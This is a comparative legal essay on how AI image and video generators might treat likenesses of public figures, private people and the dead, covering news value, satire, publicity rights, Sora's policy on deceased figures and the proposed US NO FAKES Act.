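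A generated picture may contain false information that nobody intended. A reporter can write that the police and the witnesses disagree about who moved first, but a picture of the scene has to show somebody moving first or avoid that moment. The model must also choose faces, gestures and distances, and readers cannot tell which of these are based on evidence.

However, news organisations have long published pictures that don't record events. A diagram of a train crash or a drawing of a battle helps readers follow a complicated account. European judges generally let journalists choose their reporting techniques, and they accepted the St. Moritz picture of 2002 although its news value came entirely from the article. An illustration can also be less hurtful than a photograph. A plain drawing of the street in Ajaccio could have shown where Érignac fell without showing his face. Pictures can also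 be used for commentary, such as an image of two party leaders playing chess that expresses an opinion about their negotiations.

The argument against invented pictures holds when they are used as evidence, but it doesn't rule out using them to explain or comment. The comparison with the St. Moritz photograph is limited because that photograph was real, and Caroline's holiday during her father's illness was part of the story. An invented picture can gain news value from the text it accompanies only if it stays within the facts the text can support, or if viewers can see that it expresses an opinion.

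A courtroom sketch is the easiest case to defend. French law bans recording and filming once a hearing has opened, as the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 330 du 24 mars 2020 (19-81.769)* (2020) explains, and US federal courts keep cameras out of criminal trials. Unlike an artist in the room, a model has to work from a reporter's description of where people sat and what the defendant wore. A drawing based on that description gives readers some idea of a public hearing they could not watch. Adding a smirk, though, would amount to reporting an attitude that nobody had observed in the defendant. The model should use the reporter's details and keep faces neutral unless the reporter described an expression. It should also make the result look like a drawing, because a realistic video of the hearing would look like a forbidden recording.

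A model needs to take more care when it reconstructs an event that nobody filmed. Suppose a parliamentary inquiry has found that a minister met an arms dealer in a hotel bar. A drawing of the two at a table illustrates that finding. If the user asks for an envelope of cash between them, the model should leave it out unless the user can point to a source for it, because it adds an accusation that the inquiry did not make. Where accounts conflict on an important detail, the model can draw both versions or an earlier moment on which they agree. For recent events, it may need to search the news because its training data may be out of date.

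The topic of a picture is not enough to determine whether a model should make it, as a fabricated arrest photograph shows. The arrest of a leading politician is of general interest, but if no arrest took place, the picture has no factual basis and misinforms people. Even if the police did arrest her, a realistic fake would invent the handcuffs, the crowd and the look on her face. People would probably take these details as evidence while she is still presumed innocent. A model should refuse to make the photograph in both cases, though a label or obvious satire might change that. For a real arrest, it can offer a simple drawing that shows only the confirmed facts.

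### What a model can read from a prompt

Some of the factors that judges use are visible in a request, while others depend on what the user does later.

| Factor | What the model can tell |
|---|---|
| Topic | Usually clear, and often possible to check |
| Setting | Clear if the user describes it, for example a parliament or a bedroom |
| Private or public conduct | Usually clear, though an event the model does not know about can change the answer |
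| Link between scene and topic | Often clear, especially if the user supplies the article |
| Truth of the account | Sometimes, but much less often for recent or local events |
| Form of the picture | Fully, because the model chooses it |
| How someone took an uploaded photograph | Seldom |
| Publisher, purpose and later use | Unknown, apart from what the user says |

The model should give most weight to the topic, the setting, the conduct and the link between them. A minister speaking in parliament about a tax bill passes on all four. A scene showing her in her bathroom does not, even if the prompt mentions the bill. As in the Rose Ball problem, a newsworthy topic doesn't help a scene unrelated to it.

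A user's claim to be a journalist should change little. The model can't verify it, and a blogger may have as good a reason to discuss the tax bill as a newspaper. Because the model can't determine where the picture will be used, the test should be whether the picture would still be fair to the person without the article. By that test, the model would refuse to generate a picture of Caroline's 2002 walk in St. Moritz, though judges allowed the real photograph. A magazine would lose little from this refusal, because only the real photograph could show that she had been there.

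New York's real-relationship test would be simple to automate, but a company should not adopt it. Any large family would have suited *Omni*'s article, and any teenage girl would have suited *YM*'s. A model can invent people for both articles, so it has no reason to use a real person's face for a story that is not about that person.

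## Public figures, private people and the dead

News value depends mainly on a picture's topic, but courts also consider who is in it. A magazine that is allowed to show a minister quarrelling with a colleague in a restaurant may have no right to show the schoolteacher at the next table. German courts used to sort well-known people into classes for this purpose but later stopped. The US Supreme Court adopted its own classes for defamation cases in 1974, and American courts still use them.

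### Why Germany gave up its classes

German courts derived the shorthand "person of contemporary history" from the KUG's exception for contemporary history and distinguished two kinds. Haufe's *Zulässige unbewilligte Bildaufnahmenveröffentlichung Prominenter*, the 2007 judgment on Princess Caroline's holiday photographs, defines both. A "relative" person of contemporary history had attracted interest through a particular event, and the press could show them without consent only in connection with that event. An "absolute" person of contemporary history, such as Caroline under the old rule, attracted general attention because of their status and importance.

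A court that relied on either label could decide a case too early. In the early 1970s a television channel planned a film about the murder of four soldiers at Lebach. It would have named and shown a man who had helped the killers and was soon due for release from prison. The Bundesverfassungsgericht, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, recounts that a court in Mainz rejected his attempt to block the film because he was "relatively a personality of contemporary history". The Constitutional Court stopped the film in 1973 because his interest in returning to society by then outweighed the public's interest in seeing his face again.

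The absolute class was even broader. In 2002 the Federal Court of Justice let the newspaper *Bild* use a photograph of Marlene Dietrich in a television commercial for a supplement on contemporary history. According to Transblawg's *General Right of Personality*, a post by a legal translator, the court reasoned that the press could freely use any picture of an absolute person.

German judges stopped deciding cases on a person's public status alone after Princess Caroline of Monaco won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2004. Under the 2007 judgment, they still weigh fame along with other facts, because it can make a report more informative.

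### Gertz and the American categories

In 1969 the magazine of the John Birch Society, an ultraconservative group, called the lawyer Elmer Gertz a "Communist-fronter". According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc*, Gertz was representing a family who were suing a policeman for shooting their son. He sued for libel. Officials and public figures win libel cases only if they prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and the lower courts applied that standard to Gertz.

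The US Supreme Court's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* held that he was a private person and did not have to meet it. The judgment describes three ways of becoming a public figure:

- General public figures have so much power and influence that they count as public for all purposes.
- Limited-purpose public figures have "thrust themselves to the forefront of particular public controversies" to influence the outcome. This is the more common kind.
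- Involuntary public figures have done nothing to seek attention. The court thought they must be "exceedingly rare".

Gertz had served on city committees and appeared at the inquest into the boy's death. The US Supreme Court held that neither made him a public figure, because someone who isn't generally famous should be judged by the part they played in the controversy at issue.

The judges gave two reasons for protecting private people more than public figures. Public figures usually have better access to the media and can answer a false statement. More importantly, they have generally accepted the risk of scrutiny by seeking office or prominence. The first reason is weaker than it seems because, as the judges conceded in a footnote, a reply rarely undoes the harm of a lie.

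Three years earlier, some justices had preferred a test based on the topic, under which even a private person would have to prove knowing or reckless falsehood if the story concerned a matter of public interest. The majority in *Gertz* rejected that test, partly because judges would have to decide case by case which topics qualified. American defamation law shifted its focus from the topic to the person, while German image law later shifted the other way. The *Gertz* majority admitted that weighing each case separately might be fairer in theory, but chose broad categories because they were more predictable and easier to supervise. Those advantages would also appeal to a company handling millions of requests.

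A drafter can use the American categories to think about a person's role, but should not borrow the rule on fault. That rule protects publishers who make honest mistakes, and someone who asks for a realistic picture of an event that never happened already knows the picture is false.

The categories also help with private people who suddenly become widely known. In 1976 *Time* magazine argued that Mary Alice Firestone was a public figure because her divorce from a tyre heir had been a cause célèbre in Florida. The US Supreme Court refused to treat every controversy that interests the public as a "public controversy". On that reasoning, a bridesmaid remains a private person even if forty million people watch a video of her falling into a swimming pool. A news site may well be free to show the clip, but her brief fame does not justify generating new scenes in which she is drunk or under arrest.

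### The public role in French law

French judges look for a link between the picture and the person's public activity, and have no official classes of public figure. A mayor generally can't object to an informative picture of herself opening a school, but a picture of her at home normally requires her consent. Private people involved in a news event, like the woman injured at Saint-Michel station, can lose some protection, but pictures of them must still respect human dignity.

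The press may not expose someone's intimate life just because they hold office or are famous. In *Société de Conception de Presse et d’Édition c. France* (2016), which concerned the photograph of the kidnapped Ilan Halimi, the European Court of Human Rights restated this principle and added that it must apply all the more to an ordinary person. Being related to someone famous doesn't give a person a public role either. Relatives also have no claim to the famous person's picture, because the Cour de cassation (2005) held that only the people shown in a photograph can claim for injury to their image.

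The three laws use different tests, but a policy could combine them roughly as follows.

| Person | What the public role covers | What usually stays private |
|---|---|---|
| Politician | Office, campaigns and conduct that bears on fitness for office | Home, intimate life and most family matters |
| Official such as a police officer | The official act under discussion | The rest of their life, and often their identity |
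| Entertainer | Performances, public appearances and public statements | Holidays, illness and relationships |
| Adult relative of a famous person | Events in which they take part themselves | Everything that is interesting only because of the relationship |
| Child of a famous person | At most, official occasions such as a royal ceremony | Almost everything |
| Private person who goes viral | The event that drew attention, for a limited time | Other scenes, real or invented |

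Politicians have the widest public role. In *Gertz* the US Supreme Court repeated that the public's interest extends to "anything which might touch on an official's fitness for office", which can include private dishonesty. A drawing of a transport minister failing a breath test therefore falls within the minister's public role if the test really took place. The policeman who raised his baton against a pharmacist had a much narrower role, and the German court protected his identity even though he was on duty.

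Children need separate treatment because they did not choose their parents' fame. Even when German law still had a class of "absolute" public figures, the Constitutional Court made an exception for children. In 1999 it upheld the main judgment on the paparazzi pictures of Caroline of Monaco, except for the ones of her with her children.

### What fame takes away and what it adds

Famous people have a weaker claim to be left alone than private people, but a stronger claim to be paid for the use of their likeness. German courts recognised this early. *German law* (Beverley-Smith, Ohly and Lucas-Schloetter, 2009) reports that in 1910 the airship pioneer Count Zeppelin stopped someone from registering his name and portrait as a trade mark.

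The Bundesgerichtshof's *Marlene Dietrich Case BGH 1 ZR 49/97* (1999) explains that a face or voice usually acquires market value through fame, which often comes from achievements in sport or the arts. Advertisers pay because they want the public's good opinion of a star to carry over to a product, such as a car or a lipstick. Using a star's picture without permission may therefore harm her financially more than it harms her honour.

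A private person, by contrast, tends to suffer more humiliation than financial loss. In 1958 Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided the case of a brewer and amateur rider whose photograph had appeared without his consent in an advertisement for a sexual tonic. The court called it "absurd" to base his compensation on an imaginary licence fee, since that would imply that he might have sold his dignity for enough money. It has since become more willing to award such fees. Under its *I ZR 182/04* (2006), an unauthorised commercial user generally owes a reasonable fee even if the person depicted would never have agreed. But a fee for an unknown brewer's face would probably be small and a poor measure of his humiliation.

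American publicity law follows market value more closely. *Midler*, for example, protects only well-known singers' voices. Benabou opposes a property right in everyone's likeness but accepts that models, athletes, influencers and reality television stars may have worked to make theirs valuable.

### Why a single list of public figures fails

The easiest way for a product to account for a person's standing is a list of famous names. A company can either block or permit depictions of the people on the list, but each choice gets one side of the inversion wrong.

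If the model refuses to depict anyone on the list, a user can't get a cartoon of the finance minister stuck in her own tax form, which all three laws would usually protect as political speech. The user can still get a picture of an unlisted colleague in a prison cell, even though the people with the strongest privacy claims will never be on the list.

A list of famous people whom a model may depict would still protect a private colleague, but it would give the people on it too little protection. It would allow a picture of the finance minister in the bath, although the scene is unrelated to her office. It would also allow a clone of a singer to perform a new album that competes with her own. The singer would get less protection because she is famous, even though her commercial claim is strongest in this case.

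Under a rule tied to the public role, the model first identifies the role that makes the person known, then checks whether the requested scene belongs to it. The tax-form cartoon passes this test, but the bath scene does not. A list of names can still help the model recognise people, as long as the name alone never decides the outcome.

Entertainers are the hardest case for this rule, because their public role is also what they sell. A drawing of a singer on stage can illustrate a concert review. A realistic recording of her voice singing a song she never recorded also stays within her public role, but it could replace work she might have been paid for. The rule should therefore also require consent when the output would replace a performance or an endorsement that the person could sell, even if the scene is public.

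Assessing a person's role takes more judgment than using a list, and the model will sometimes get the role wrong. It may not know that a retired judge has just entered politics, or that a woman known for one lawsuit left public life ten years ago. The company can reduce these errors by letting the model search for current information and by having it treat a role as limited to the subject that first made the person known, unless they have since taken on a wider one.

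Vague wording in a model's rules would cause more trouble. Marlene Dietrich's daughter asked for an order against commercial uses of her mother's name and picture, with an exception for art and for legitimate public interest in an "absolute person of contemporary history". The judges found this too uncertain because the parties disagreed about where that boundary lay and would have had to argue about it again when someone enforced the order. They instead tied the prohibition to particular uses, such as the agreement with Fiat. A rule telling a model that "public figures may be depicted where there is a legitimate interest" would have the same defect, so the drafter should add examples for each role.

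### The dead in German law

For ten years after a person's death, section 22 of the KUG requires their relatives' consent to distribute or publicly display pictures of them. Two disputes about actors show what German law protects beyond that.

Klaus Mann wrote the novel *Mephisto* in exile in 1936. Its main character, Hendrik Höfgen, is an actor who advances his career by serving the Nazis. Mann modelled him on Gustaf Gründgens, Mann's former brother-in-law. In August 1963, a publisher announced that it would release the book in West Germany. Gründgens died that October, and his adopted son sued and eventually obtained a ban.

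In *Mephisto* (BVerfGE 30, 173, 1971), the Bundesverfassungsgericht separated two rights that the lower courts had combined. It held that only a living person has the right to free development of the personality, but that human dignity requires the state to protect people from degradation even after they die. Judges had to weigh that duty against artistic freedom, partly by asking how far Klaus Mann's novel had turned the actor Gustaf Gründgens into an independent character. The court split evenly on whether the lower courts had done this properly, so the ban on the novel stood. The decision is therefore good authority for protecting dignity after death, but much weaker authority for banning a novel.

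The Bundesverfassungsgericht (2018) later held that the law never protects the respect due to a dead person more than it protects a living person's honour. If a policy lets users mock living presidents, German law therefore gives no reason to forbid the same joke about dead ones.

In the Marlene Dietrich case, the Bundesgerichtshof let heirs inherit the commercial part of the right to close a gap in protection. Fiat had sold a hundred cars of a special "Marlene" model. Relatives could already act to stop such uses, but a use has often ended before they hear of it, and a dead person can't suffer a loss that money would compensate. The court thought it unfair that any stranger could then take the value Dietrich had created.

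An estate's permission may not be enough for a system to rely on. Heirs must respect the dead person's express or presumed wishes, and commercial use of a picture also needs the consent of the relatives entitled under the KUG, who may not be the heirs. For example, a son who inherits the rights could approve an advertisement that the widow can still stop.

The constitution doesn't require this commercial right. Hilger (2006), in *Federal Constitutional Court on the Inheritability of Assets*, reports a second Dietrich case, about a photocopier advertisement that imitated a scene from *The Blue Angel*. The Constitutional Court held that civil judges were free to recognise the right, but that the constitution protects the dead from commercial exploitation only when the exploitation also violates their dignity.

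In the same year the Federal Court of Justice limited the commercial right to ten years after death. The heirs of the actor Klaus Kinski, who died in 1991, had objected to the use of kinski-klaus.de to advertise an exhibition about him. According to Krohn's *Domains Named After Deceased Famous People* (2007), the court added that heirs may not "control or even dictate" how the public discusses a person's life and work, which matters even during those ten years.

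### French relatives and American estates

In France the right to one's own image ends at death. The singer Henri Salvador won a case over a cheap compilation album that used his photograph. After he died in 2008, his widow sued over similar digital albums, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation held that she could not rely on his image right. Sanson explains in *Validation de la commercialisation de compilations de chansons d’Henri Salvador* that the right had not passed to her.

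In French civil cases, the right to privacy also ends at death. The Cour de cassation (1999) upheld a ban on *Le Grand Secret*, a book by President Mitterrand's doctor, because it broke medical secrecy. But the family could not sue over the president's own privacy, since that right had ended when he died. The court's criminal chamber, however, had held in 1998 that the protection of private life continues after death.

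Relatives can still sue for an injury of their own, whether or not the dead person was famous. As the European Court of Human Rights recounts, they may object to a picture if it harms them by offending the person's memory or the respect due to the dead. In the Halimi case, French judges ordered the publisher to pay Halimi's mother €20,000 and two sisters €10,000 each as provisional compensation.

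Benabou also looks for protection in the moral right that lets performers object to distortions of their work. She would like someone to be able to defend dead performers who have no heirs, or whose heirs ignore their wishes. Heirs can also be unpredictable. She gives the example of Victor Hugo's family, who sued over a sequel to *Les Misérables*, partly because it brought Inspector Javert back to life, but did not object to Disney's cartoon of *Notre-Dame de Paris*, in which characters who die in the novel survive.

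American estates rely mostly on state publicity rights. New York's law on publicity rights after death took effect in May 2021. It covers people who lived in the state when they died and whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value at death or gained it because of their death, according to Skadden's *Two Newly Enacted New York Laws Will Regulate Certain AI-Generated Images* (2026). Advertisers and other commercial users need consent from the heirs or executors. A separate rule protects dead performers against digital replicas.

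New York strengthened that rule on 11 December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York State Of Mind* (2026) explains that producers could previously avoid liability by stating in the credits that the replica was unauthorised. The amendment removed this option and the requirement that a reasonable observer would take the replica for a real performance. A replica now only has to be highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person.

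The exceptions include satire, criticism, news, documentaries and biographical drama, even with some invention. A producer can therefore use a replica of a dead actor to play him in a film about his life. But the producer needs consent to cast the replica as a detective in a new thriller, because the actor would have been paid to do that work. The second question in the role-based rule draws nearly the same distinction, and a model can often answer it from the prompt.

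| Law | Who may object | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Relatives, and heirs over commercial use | Ten years, or longer against serious attacks on dignity |
| France | Relatives who suffer an injury of their own | No fixed term |
| New York | The holders of the person's publicity rights | 40 years |
| California | The holders of the person's publicity rights | 70 years |

The same reversal applies after death. If a stranger animated the likeness of a murdered student whose face had no commercial value, New York's publicity law would give the estate nothing, but in France the student's mother might have a strong claim.

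### Sora and the "recently deceased"

When Sora launched in 2025, its consent rule applied only to living people, so users also made videos of dead people, including Martin Luther King Jr., Robin Williams, Tupac Shakur and Stephen Hawking. Williams's daughter Zelda called the videos a waste of time and energy and wrote, "it's NOT what he'd want". King's daughter Bernice said she felt the same about videos of her father and asked for them to stop.

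OpenAI responded in October with an opt-out that let representatives of "recently deceased" public figures ask it to stop users from depicting those figures. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* quotes the company's view that there were "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures", but that public figures and their families should ultimately have control. Williams had died in 2014 and King in 1968, and OpenAI didn't say what "recently" meant.

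MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* reports that OpenAI changed Sora again later that month after complaints from King's family and promised stronger protection for historical figures. King had been dead for 57 years, so protection was evidently no longer limited to people who had died recently.

The talent agency CAA wanted more than an opt-out. It said that control, permission and compensation were fundamental rights and accused OpenAI of dismissing them. An opt-out also requires families to find the videos and then prove their authority to act for the dead person. Because OpenAI's version covered only public figures, the parents of the murdered student could not use it.

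Ashkhen Kazaryan, a free-speech specialist, explained Sora's original rule as legal caution. American libel law protects only the living, so OpenAI was "dipping their toe in the water" by allowing depictions of the dead, she told Rowe. She did not object to the opt-out, but there is a serious free-speech objection to it, best stated in the Kinski judgment. An estate with a general veto could block a critical portrait of a politician, or a history teacher's scene of King organising the Montgomery bus boycott. The families' complaint is stronger against videos that attribute invented words or jokes to a dead person than against accounts of what that person did in public.

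How long the law protects a dead person's likeness doesn't settle how a model should depict them. By October 2025 Robin Williams had been dead for eleven years, just too long for a commercial claim in Germany, while California's term for him runs until 2084. OpenAI's mistake was to allow or block all videos of a person together. Anyone could make Martin Luther King Jr. say anything until OpenAI blocked his likeness, which apparently ruled out even a fair historical scene.

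### A rule for depicting the dead

A policy should replace "recently deceased" with a number of years. Ten is reasonable because it has a basis in German law and covers the period when most relatives' grief is likely strongest. During that time, the model could treat the dead person much like a living one. It would allow scenes from their public role and refuse invented private scenes unless reliable evidence shows that the person agreed before death or that close relatives agree now.

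Ten years after a person's death, relatives should no longer be able to stop ordinary depictions. The model should still refuse to degrade the dead, for example by showing a real murder victim being tortured, even if no one has complained. New performances by a realistic replica need the estate's permission for as long as the applicable state law requires. Historical and biographical scenes should never need that permission, though the company may have to restrict their realism for other reasons.

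A dead person's clear instructions should outrank the heirs' wishes. If an actor wrote that nobody should ever recreate his voice, his children's contract with a studio shouldn't override that. The company will have to keep such instructions in a record that the model can check, because the model can't distinguish a genuine executor from a fan.

Most people die without leaving instructions about their likeness or an estate with lawyers to protect it. A user who uploads an old photograph of her grandmother and asks the model to colour it is almost certainly doing nothing wrong, and the model should not ask her for proof. If she wants the grandmother to speak in a cloned voice, the model has less reason to rely on her word alone. Her uncle may find the recording unbearable, and his objection would carry as much weight as her wish to make it.

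## Satire, fiction and art

A cartoonist might draw a finance minister caught in her own tax form, and a novelist might give a character the illness of the novelist's former lover. Neither is reporting a fact, so tests for news value, which favor accuracy, are of little use here. Courts in Germany, France and the United States have each had to decide how much the law should let artists invent about real people.

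### Caricature and the novel in Germany

Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law guarantees artistic freedom without the express limits that apply to the press. Other constitutional rights, above all human dignity, can still restrict it.

In the early 1980s the left-wing magazine *konkret* printed drawings by Rainer Hachfeld that showed Franz Josef Strauß, the conservative premier of Bavaria, as a pig copulating with another pig in a judge's robe. A Hamburg court convicted Hachfeld of insult, and the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the conviction in 1987. Using a method that dates from the 1920s, the constitutional court first restated the drawings' message without the satire: Strauß was using the judiciary for his own ends and enjoying it. It then assessed the message and its satirical form separately, with more tolerance for the form because satire has to exaggerate.

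The drawings' satirical form, rather than their underlying message, decided the case. Caricaturists often draw politicians as animals, but the judges thought these drawings used the sexual act to deny Strauß his dignity as a person. German courts do not weigh dignity against other rights, so artistic freedom could not protect the drawings.

The European Court of Human Rights was more tolerant in 2007. The Austrian artist Otto Mühl had made a painting of politicians and clergymen having sex with one another. Their heads were cut from newspaper photographs. A former politician shown in the painting obtained a ban on exhibiting it. The court held that the ban violated free expression, because nobody could take the scene for a record of his private life. The vote was four to three, so the judgment doesn't show that the Strauß drawings would be lawful today.

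In the same year the Federal Constitutional Court decided the case of *Esra*, a novel by Maxim Biller about a love affair. Biller's former girlfriend recognised herself in the title character and her mother in Esra's mother, and both women sued. The court had split evenly over the ban on *Mephisto* in 1971. This time a majority of five to three agreed on a formula with two parts:

- The more closely a character matches the real person, the more serious the injury to that person's rights.
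- The more a story touches specially protected areas of someone's life, such as sexuality, the more the author must fictionalise.

The court also presumed that a novel is fiction, so someone who sues has to show more than that readers can recognise her. This presumption helped Biller against the mother. The book portrays her harshly, but largely through stories the narrator has heard from others, and the court held that banning it for her sake violated artistic freedom. The former girlfriend won because the narrator describes sex with Esra as his own direct experience and the book describes the serious illness of Esra's daughter.

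The dissenting judges objected that nobody can measure art by the amount of reality in it. The objection is serious, because readers of *Esra* could not know which intimate scenes had happened. But a judge or a model can apply the formula without knowing this, because it depends on how recognisable the person is and how intimate the material is, and both are visible in the text.

### French caricature and the voodoo doll

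French copyright law permits parody, pastiche and caricature within the customs of the genre, and French judges apply similar customs when a work uses a person's image. A caricaturist may distort and mock as long as people can recognise the humour and the work does more than humiliate.

In October 2008 a French publisher sold a voodoo doll of President Nicolas Sarkozy with twelve needles and a mock manual. The doll carried some of his best-known phrases, including "get lost, you poor jerk", which he had said to a man who refused to shake his hand. Sarkozy asked a Paris court to ban the doll, but it refused, treating the doll as permissible humour. A month later the appeal court decided that encouraging people to stick needles into the doll violated his dignity, but that a ban would be disproportionate. It awarded him one euro and ordered the publisher to print a notice about the violation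 on the box.

A Paris judge chose a similar remedy in 2013 for *Belle et Bête*, Marcela Iacub's book about her affair with the politician Dominique Strauss-Kahn. The judge let the book stay on sale but ordered a notice in every copy and €50,000 in damages. Strauss-Kahn was awarded more than Sarkozy had been over the doll, but neither man could stop the sale of the work.

A company can borrow the idea of a response short of refusal. If one detail causes the injury, the model can offer a version of the joke without it. A notice like the one a court ordered on a box would be less reliable, because a user can crop out anything the model adds to a picture.

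### Falwell and the American protection of parody

In 1983 the pornographic magazine *Hustler* parodied an advertising campaign in which celebrities talked about their "first time" drinking Campari. The parody showed the television preacher Jerry Falwell and an invented interview in which he recalled drunken sex with his mother in an outhouse. Small print at the bottom read "ad parody – not to be taken seriously".

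The trial judge dismissed Falwell's claim over the use of his name and likeness. The jury rejected his libel claim because nobody could reasonably take the interview as fact, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. In *Hustler v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned that award. It held that a public figure can't recover damages for the distress a parody causes without proving that the publisher knowingly or recklessly made a false statement of fact. The justices refused to make an exception for outrageous material because jurors would tend to find whatever they disliked outrageous.

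The ruling came less than nine months after the Strauß decision, and both cases involved sexual mockery of a powerful conservative. The German judges considered how the drawing affected Strauß's dignity, while the American judges considered whether anyone would believe the mockery in their case.

Whether people would believe a depiction is the easier of the two tests for a model to apply, and it depends less on one country's idea of dignity. But *Hustler* does not protect everything a user might call a parody. Falwell lost because the jury had found that nobody would believe the interview. That reasoning would not cover a realistic fake recording of him confessing to tax fraud, which people might believe.

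### The transformative use test

Falwell sued over emotional distress, but celebrities more often complain that someone has sold their likeness. California's Supreme Court borrowed an idea from copyright law for such cases in *Comedy III v. Saderup* (2001). Gary Saderup had made a charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a film comedy trio, and sold it on prints and T-shirts. The court asked whether the likeness was one of the "raw materials" of an original work or its "very sum and substance". If the artist has added enough new expression, the use is transformative and free speech protects it. Saderup lost because the judges thought his drawing was skilled but added nothing significant to the men's faces.

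Two years later, in *Winter v. DC Comics*, the same court ruled against the rock musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter. A comic book had featured the villains Johnny and Edgar Autumn, who were half human and half worm and had the musicians' long white hair. The court called the characters fanciful and thought that fans who wanted pictures of the Winter brothers were unlikely to buy the comic instead.

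Electronic Arts made video games about American college football, with players who matched real students in position, shirt number, height and home state. Two former quarterbacks, Ryan Hart and Sam Keller, sued separately. In 2013 two federal appeals courts ruled for them, each by two votes to one, because the games showed them playing college football, which was what they were known for. The company argued that users could change a player's appearance, but the court in *Hart* rejected this defence because a company could then escape liability by adding an editing menu. An AI company that relies on its users' freedom to alter a face should expect courts to reject that argument too.

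Under this test, Saderup would have had a stronger defense if his drawing had looked less like the Three Stooges. An artist who aims for a good likeness gets less protection the closer she comes to it, which is awkward for portraits and more so for films about real people.

The problem nearly arose in *De Havilland v. FX* (2018). The television series *Feud* dramatised the rivalry between Bette Davis and Joan Crawford and included the actress Olivia de Havilland as a character. De Havilland objected to an invented interview and to a line in which her character calls her sister a "bitch". A trial judge let her case proceed, but California's appeal court reversed the decision, holding that a person portrayed in such a work "does not own history" and cannot veto the portrayal. The court doubted that the transformative use test was needed, but thought the series would pass it because de Havilland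 was a small part of a much larger story.

If FX had used a digital replica of the young de Havilland, the series would have copied her face while telling an equally original story. A judge who considered the whole series would protect it, but one who focused on the replica might not. Preminger and Kugler, who want stricter rules for deepfakes, think the traditional protection for films is too broad here. They would require the performer's permission for many such uses. Bunker and Erickson (2019) criticize the test because many courts have no clear idea how to apply it, and they argue that this confusion almost certainly deters lawful speech.

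A 2023 US Supreme Court ruling on copyright has added to the uncertainty. Andy Warhol had made a series of silkscreens from Lynn Goldsmith's photograph of the musician Prince. The Court held that licensing one of them to a magazine was not a transformative use of her photograph, because both pictures served to illustrate articles about Prince and new meaning alone was not enough. This complicates likeness law because *Comedy III* had used Warhol's celebrity portraits as its example of transformative art. *SCOTUS Prince ruling against fair use in Goldsmith Andy Warhol case* (2023) also raises this point.

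If courts applied the Warhol ruling's approach to likeness law, a satirical portrait sold as a poster might lose protection because ordinary posters of the same star serve the same purpose. Bartholomew (2026), in *Publicity Rights After Warhol*, warns of this and argues that likeness law should keep its own transformative test to preserve its balance between identity and free speech. He seems right, because the ruling compares the purposes of two works, and a face has no purpose to compare. The ruling does suggest asking whether the new work would replace something the person sells, a useful question that the court in *Winter* had already considered.

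A policy for AI models should set separate tests for whether people would believe a depiction is real and whether it would replace a paid performance. It shouldn't adopt the transformative use test, because everything a generator produces is new in some sense, and the amount of novelty doesn't separate a harmless film scene from a convincing fake.

### What the NO FAKES bill would change

On 20 May 2026, Senator Chris Coons and 15 co-sponsors introduced the latest version of the NO FAKES Act, a proposed federal law on digital replicas. The committee's text (U.S. Senate, *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, 2026) would give every individual a property right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. It would cover only highly realistic replicas, so it would not apply to drawn cartoons or novels.

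Anyone who knowingly made an unauthorised replica available to the public would be liable, with damages starting at $5,000 per work for an individual. The bill would also cover products designed or marketed mainly to copy specific people without permission. A company that offers a general image generator would usually avoid liability, but it would have to respond to takedown notices if it also hosted its users' videos.

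The bill has exclusions for the following uses:

- news, if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it;
- documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they create the false impression that the person really took part;
- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody, if the use is "consistent with the public interest";
- fleeting or negligible uses;
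- advertisements for any of these works, if the replica is relevant to them.

None of the exclusions applies to sexually explicit material, and a label stating that a replica is unauthorised or AI-generated would be no defence.

In *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment*, Bigman compares the 2025 version, which already had the public-interest wording, with state laws. New York's exception for satire about dead performers has no such condition. If someone remade the Campari parody from *Hustler* as a video, a judge applying the public-interest wording might have to decide whether a joke about a preacher and his mother serves the public interest, a question the Supreme Court did not ask in that case.

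The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June 2026. Several senators still had reservations, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Mike Lee feared it would "inadvertently chill free speech", and Alex Padilla thought the new version was much improved but unfinished.

On 30 September the bill's other main sponsor, Marsha Blackburn, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz blocked it, as any single senator can under that procedure. *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (Chapman, 2026) reports that Cruz had supported the bill in committee. He now asked whether it might cover satire from sites like *The Onion*, or the AI-generated pictures and videos that President Trump regularly shares, and offered to work with Blackburn on the text. *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to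 Pass NO FAKES Act* (Galindo, 2026) reports that in November Lourd, the head of the talent agency CAA, urged Congress in the *New York Times* to pass the bill.

### Critics and defenders of the bill

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, signed a letter against the bill with the American Civil Liberties Union and others. It expects platforms to delete videos before checking whether they are lawful, because a platform has to guess whether a video is satire and a wrong guess could cost it up to $750,000 per work.

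The committee's text supports only part of this. The $750,000 maximum applies to platforms that made no good-faith effort to meet their duties. For others, the figure is $25,000 per work, or the victim's actual loss if that is higher. A platform that reasonably believes something isn't a replica owes only actual damages. But that protection does not cover a reasonable belief that a real replica is satire, so EFF's main point holds.

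EFF's *Tell Congress* (2026) also raises weaker objections. It predicts that platforms will need filters for anything that might be a replica. The committee's text requires some platforms to find copies that match a replica someone has already reported, but otherwise imposes no duty to monitor. EFF also warns that background actors could sign away the rights to their faces. Under the text, nobody could sell these rights outright while alive, and a licence would need a signature and a reasonably specific description of the uses. However, the limits on licences would not apply where a union agreement covers replicas.

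Sheffner, who wrote about the 2025 version, worries most about filmmakers. He thinks vague wording blurs the exceptions meant to protect them. A law that restricts speech because of its content must serve a compelling interest and go no further than necessary. Protecting a living actor's income might be such an interest, he argues, but a dead actor has no income to protect. The bill's protection could last up to 70 years after death if the estate keeps using the likeness. Sheffner's employer, the Motion Picture Association, nevertheless endorsed the 2025 bill.

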